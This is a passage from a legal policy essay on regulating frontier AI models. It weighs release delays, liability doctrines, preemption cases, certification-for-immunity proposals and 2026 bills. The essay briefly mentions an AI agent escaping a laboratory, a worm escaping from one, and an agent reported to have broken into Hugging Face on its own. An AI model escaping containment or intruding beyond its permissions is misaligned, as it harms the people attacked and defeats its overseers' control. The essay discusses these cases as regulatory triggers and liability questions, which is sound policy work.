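This reply answers the objection about cost better than the one about favouritism. Because the top tier has so few companies, a two-month delay for one helps the others, and each has an interest in how officials write the tests. Public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder to hide. A high threshold also leaves out a small company that modifies a downloaded model to make it expert at hacking. A release licence is probably the wrong tool for that case, because such a company may not announce a release at all.

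### Would a delay leave defenders without help?

If a model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals can't use it for that while it is under review. Criminals, meanwhile, may be using a foreign model that is nearly as good, and the example of DeepSeek's R1 suggests that they would not have to wait long for one. In that case, a block only delays the spread of the capability.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who can use the model during it. The worst arrangement resulted from the June export control order, which cut off everyone, including people who were using Anthropic's models to repair software. The staged release of Mythos Preview was better because it gave selected organisations a head start. The July FRONTIER text would allow a staged release, since it includes the power to "restrict" a model as well as suspend it. A licence could also allow one by approving use in hospitals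 and power companies before sale to the public.

Staged access also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the early users, and a small clinic is less likely to be chosen than a large bank. When early users find a flaw and publish a repair, the flaw becomes more dangerous, because criminals can study the repair and attack everyone who has not installed it. Still, a head start of a few weeks is more useful to a hospital than receiving the model on the same day as its attackers. The objection about delay is persuasive against banning all access during review, but much less so against staged access.

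### Are the estimates too speculative?

Opponents can also say that officials would block real products because of imagined harms. The numbers in this debate do tend to be guesses. Suppose an evaluator applying the FRONTIER standard expects a model to bring $500 million in benefits and thinks it might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model fails if the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but passes if the chance is one in 10,000, which makes it $100 million. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities.

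Allowing the release is also a guess, since it assumes that the chance of a harmful failure is small enough. The burden of proof determines whether the developer or the people a failure would hurt bear the consequences of that uncertainty. Only the developer can do much to reduce it, which is a good reason to make the developer produce evidence before release, even if the government has to prove its case before imposing a long ban.

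The objection counts heavily against triggers that depend on estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Officials have a more reliable basis for acting on facts they can check, such as that the model wrote a working worm, an agent got out of the laboratory, or the developer refused to provide a version without safeguards. A law could delay a release until the developer had completed a specified investigation and answered any finding of that kind. It would still need a rule for cases where the investigation is inconclusive, and current proposals for that rule range from automatic release to indefinite delay.

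## How advance regulation and liability work together

Suppose reviewers examine a model and find nothing alarming, the developer releases it, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. If the hospital sues the developer, whether the hospital gets compensation depends on how much weight the court gives the review. The developer's lawyers will have told it before release how much passing the review would protect it in court, and that advice affects how careful the developer is.

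### Breaking a safety rule

When a company breaks a safety statute and someone gets hurt, many American courts treat the breach as negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. California presumes negligence but lets the company offer an excuse, and some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. The victim usually has to show that the legislature meant the rule to prevent that kind of accident. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not built the pens that the law required for sheep, and the sea washed the animals overboard. The owner of the sheep sued and lost, because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading.

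California's frontier AI law could raise the same problem. Its safety frameworks concern catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a developer skips a hacking test that it promised in its framework and one patient is harmed, a court might decide that the patient's injury, like the loss of the sheep, is not the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The hospital could still use the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness. Showing that the developer filed a transparency report late would help the hospital much less, since filing on time would not have stopped the worm.

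Where the doctrine applies, it gives a developer a much stronger reason to obey a rule that carries a weak penalty. A large developer may barely notice a $1 million fine, but it will care if the same breach decides a $200 million lawsuit. However, the doctrine gives it no reason to do more than the rule requires, and makes it reluctant to admit a breach to the regulator, because the hospital could use the admission in court.

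### Obeying the rule

In most American negligence cases, obeying a safety rule is some evidence of care, but the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. A developer therefore has a reason to deal with a danger it knows about even if the rules don't mention it.

A legislature can instead make compliance a complete defence. From the mid-1990s, Michigan barred most suits against drug companies over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had misled the agency or bribed an official. The state repealed the law in 2023. Under a complete defence, precautions beyond the standard give a company no extra legal protection, so the standard itself has to be right. The defence also removes the benefit Shavell found in combining a modest standard with liability, which can work better than either alone. In his example, a standard of 4 plus liability led the dangerous firm to spend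 7 on care, at a total cost to society of 28.5. If meeting the standard were a complete defence, that firm would spend only 4 and the total would rise to 33, which is higher than under regulation or liability alone.

Texas product liability law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the danger. The victim can overcome this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. The second exception is a good model for AI, because a developer that hid unfavorable information from an evaluator would risk losing the presumption.

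Under strict liability, a developer generally pays for the harm its model causes even if the model passed review, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it would prevent. But being frank with reviewers gives the developer no advantage in court.

### Two Supreme Court cases on federal approval

Federal law can also bar a state lawsuit entirely, which lawyers call preemption. Two cases a year apart show that preemption depends heavily on what Congress wrote and on what the company was free to change.

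In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Charles Riegel could not sue the manufacturer of a balloon catheter over its design and label. The catheter had burst in his artery when a doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved it through its most demanding process, on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and the Court held that this covers the duties juries enforce. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient whom a design injured but not the patients it helped. A patient can still bring some state claims if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

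*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method and it entered an artery. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million because the drug's label did not warn strongly enough against that method. The FDA had approved the label, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine because Congress had written no clause barring such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The majority also thought that lawsuits expose dangers that the FDA, with 11,000 drugs to monitor, is likely to miss.

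A manufacturer in Medtronic's position needs the FDA's permission for most changes that affect safety, and a better design does little to reduce its liability. A company in Wyeth's position has to act when it learns of a new danger. Frontier developers are more like Wyeth because they can tighten a model's safeguards within hours. A licence that froze the approved version would make them more like Medtronic and delay urgent fixes.

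Preemption also weakens the penalty for misleading regulators. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue under state law over false statements to the FDA, because policing such statements is the agency's job. An AI law that copied the preemption rule for medical devices would need its own heavy penalties for developers that mislead evaluators.

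People can still sue over harm from an activity that requires a government licence. Nuclear plants need federal licences, yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages for plutonium contamination. The White House's present review of frontier models is a weaker basis for barring state lawsuits than nuclear licensing, because the review is voluntary and rests on an executive order.

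### Evaluation reports as evidence

If no law protects an evaluation report, the hospital's lawyers can usually demand it. An exemption from public-records requests keeps the report from journalists but doesn't by itself keep it out of a lawsuit.

In other industries, Congress has tried to protect candid safety analysis without hiding the facts. In a suit for damages over an air crash, lawyers can use the factual findings of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators but not the Board's conclusions. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations, while the patient's medical records remain available to her lawyer.

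Shielding test reports from use in court is not enough to make a developer fix the flaws it finds. In the earlier example, a flaw causes $200 million in harm and costs $30 million to fix, and victims can prove it only one time in ten without a test report. If the law kept the report out of court, a developer that found the flaw would still expect to pay only $20 million in damages, so it would have no financial reason to fix the flaw or to pay for the test. The shield works only if someone else reads the report and can order the fix. A sensible version would protect the evaluator's analysis, leave logs and test results available to victims, and give the regulator everything.

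The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would remove one reason not to report incidents, but it wouldn't by itself limit what victims can claim, which after a serious incident could be far more than any fine.

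### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball's proposal, the most ambitious of this kind, would shield certified developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. He compares AI to the telephone, noting that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He adds that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, and that a single bad ruling by a court without expertise could set the American industry back by months.

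The comparison with telephones is weak in one respect, because the model writes the worm itself and its developer can train it to refuse, whereas a phone company does not write a fraudster's script.

Ball's proposal would still allow many lawsuits. It does not protect developers who are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it does not block claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. It also doesn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so the hospital could sue if the worm had escaped from the laboratory. Litigants would dispute what counts as "misuse". In the *Raine* case, OpenAI blamed the teenager's death partly on his own misuse of ChatGPT.

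California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence in suits over personal injury and property damage, but could still have been sued on other grounds, such as discrimination. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year and did not become law.

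Other bills required less of developers in return for immunity. According to Congress.wiki, the RISE Act (Office of Sen. Lummis, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025) would give some developers immunity when professionals such as doctors use their products, with exceptions including fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers that published a safety protocol. Developers would also have counted as compliant if they agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Publishing a protocol is a weak condition for immunity because the developer writes the protocol itself.

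Critics of shielding certified developers from liability object that a lenient certifier would remove both checks at once. The review would miss the danger, and the certificate would then prevent victims from challenging the review before a jury. Under ordinary negligence law, a lenient certifier does less damage because the developer still has to worry about being sued.

Ball replies that a lax certifier would risk losing its licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection. He leaves open whether victims of an earlier disaster could then sue. If they could not, the developer that caused the disaster would stay protected from claims over the harm that exposed the lax certification. Ball's reply would be much stronger if revoking the licence allowed those victims to sue.

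The exchange also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could pair strict liability for leaked model weights with a safe harbour that developers could apply for. The strict liability would give developers a strong reason to apply. Without the safe harbour, it might encourage them to publish their weights, because nobody can steal weights that are already public.

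### A certified model causes $2 billion in harm

Suppose a criminal gets a certified model to write a worm that does $2 billion of damage to hospitals and their patients. The developer can afford to pay for the damage. A further safeguard would have cost $20 million and cut the risk of this disaster from 4% to 1%, but the certifier did not require it. The safeguard was worth buying, since it would have prevented an average of $60 million in harm.

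Whether the developer adds the safeguard depends on how much weight a court gives the certificate. The percentages in the table are invented and assume a negligence rule. If the developer left the safeguard out, victims win 40% of the time when the certificate counts as evidence of care and 70% when it does not. If the developer added the safeguard, victims win 10% and 20% of the time, respectively.

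| | Full defence | Evidence of care | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment to victims after the disaster, without the safeguard | $0 | $800 million | $1.4 billion |
| Developer's expected cost before release, without the safeguard | $0 | $32 million | $56 million |
| Developer's expected cost before release, with the safeguard | $20 million | $22 million | $24 million |
| What the developer does | Leaves it out | Adds it | Adds it |

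Under the full defence, the developer saves $20 million and pays the victims nothing. Strict liability would give the victims the whole $2 billion and also make the safeguard worth buying.

Treating the certificate as evidence works here only because juries do not give it too much weight. If it cut the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 20%, leaving out the safeguard would cost the developer an expected $16 million, and the developer would no longer spend $20 million to add it. A judge could reduce this danger by telling the jury what the certifier did and did not test.

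Suppose the developer's engineers had found the weakness before release. If the certificate is a full defence, victims could argue that ignoring the engineers was reckless, which would remove the protection. That exception is necessary, but because it depends on what the developer knew, it gives the developer some reason not to let its engineers look for weaknesses. If the certificate is only evidence, the developer has more reason to tell the certifier what its engineers found, because a jury would find the approval much more persuasive if the certifier had known about the weakness. If the certificate has no legal weight, disclosure brings no such benefit and may become evidence against the developer.

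Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the protection could disappear or become a presumption of reasonable care that victims can rebut. Either change would give victims of the $2 billion worm a case and give the developer a reason to consider the safeguard. Ball admits that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit began.

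### Liability in the 2026 bills

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would limit state regulation of AI while preserving lawsuits. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Common-law remedies and laws on the use of AI would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) confirms that product liability claims would remain available.

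The hospital could therefore still sue, though perhaps not in every case. The federal car safety law also preserved common-law claims, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court barred a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. If a federal AI agency deliberately left developers a choice of safeguards, a developer could try the same argument. Congress could prevent this by stating that choosing an approved safeguard is only evidence of care.

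The draft would also protect private evaluators from claims over losses that an audited model causes. Without some protection, a firm worth $50 million might refuse to audit a model that could do $2 billion of damage. But with complete immunity, a careless evaluator would risk little more than losing its licence. Capping damages instead would keep some of the pressure to be careful. Audit reports would go to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked for them, so public enforcers would learn of problems even if victims did not.

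Democrats on the House's AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. That month's Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reports. In return, it would have imposed a duty of care on developers. The commerce secretary could have asked them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This resembles negligence law, but it applies before harm occurs. It would help victims only if the statute let them use in court a developer's failure to provide that proof.

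By contrast, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. Violations would bring civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims.

Many laws against hacking and fraud require intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent breaks into a company on its own, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

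The October House draft, Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The hospital is such a third party because it never agreed to the developer's terms of service. Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently thinks lawsuits and outside verification are compatible.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) connects advance regulation and liability most directly. It would treat a frontier model as a product, and courts would have to consider the developer's controls, safety protocols and testing before deployment when deciding whether the model was defective. Good testing would help the developer in court but wouldn't guarantee that it wins, as in the middle column of the table.

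Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If the testing bill comes first, it should state what legal effect passing a test has in court. Congress never settled that question for prescription drugs, so the Supreme Court had to decide it in *Wyeth v. Levine*.
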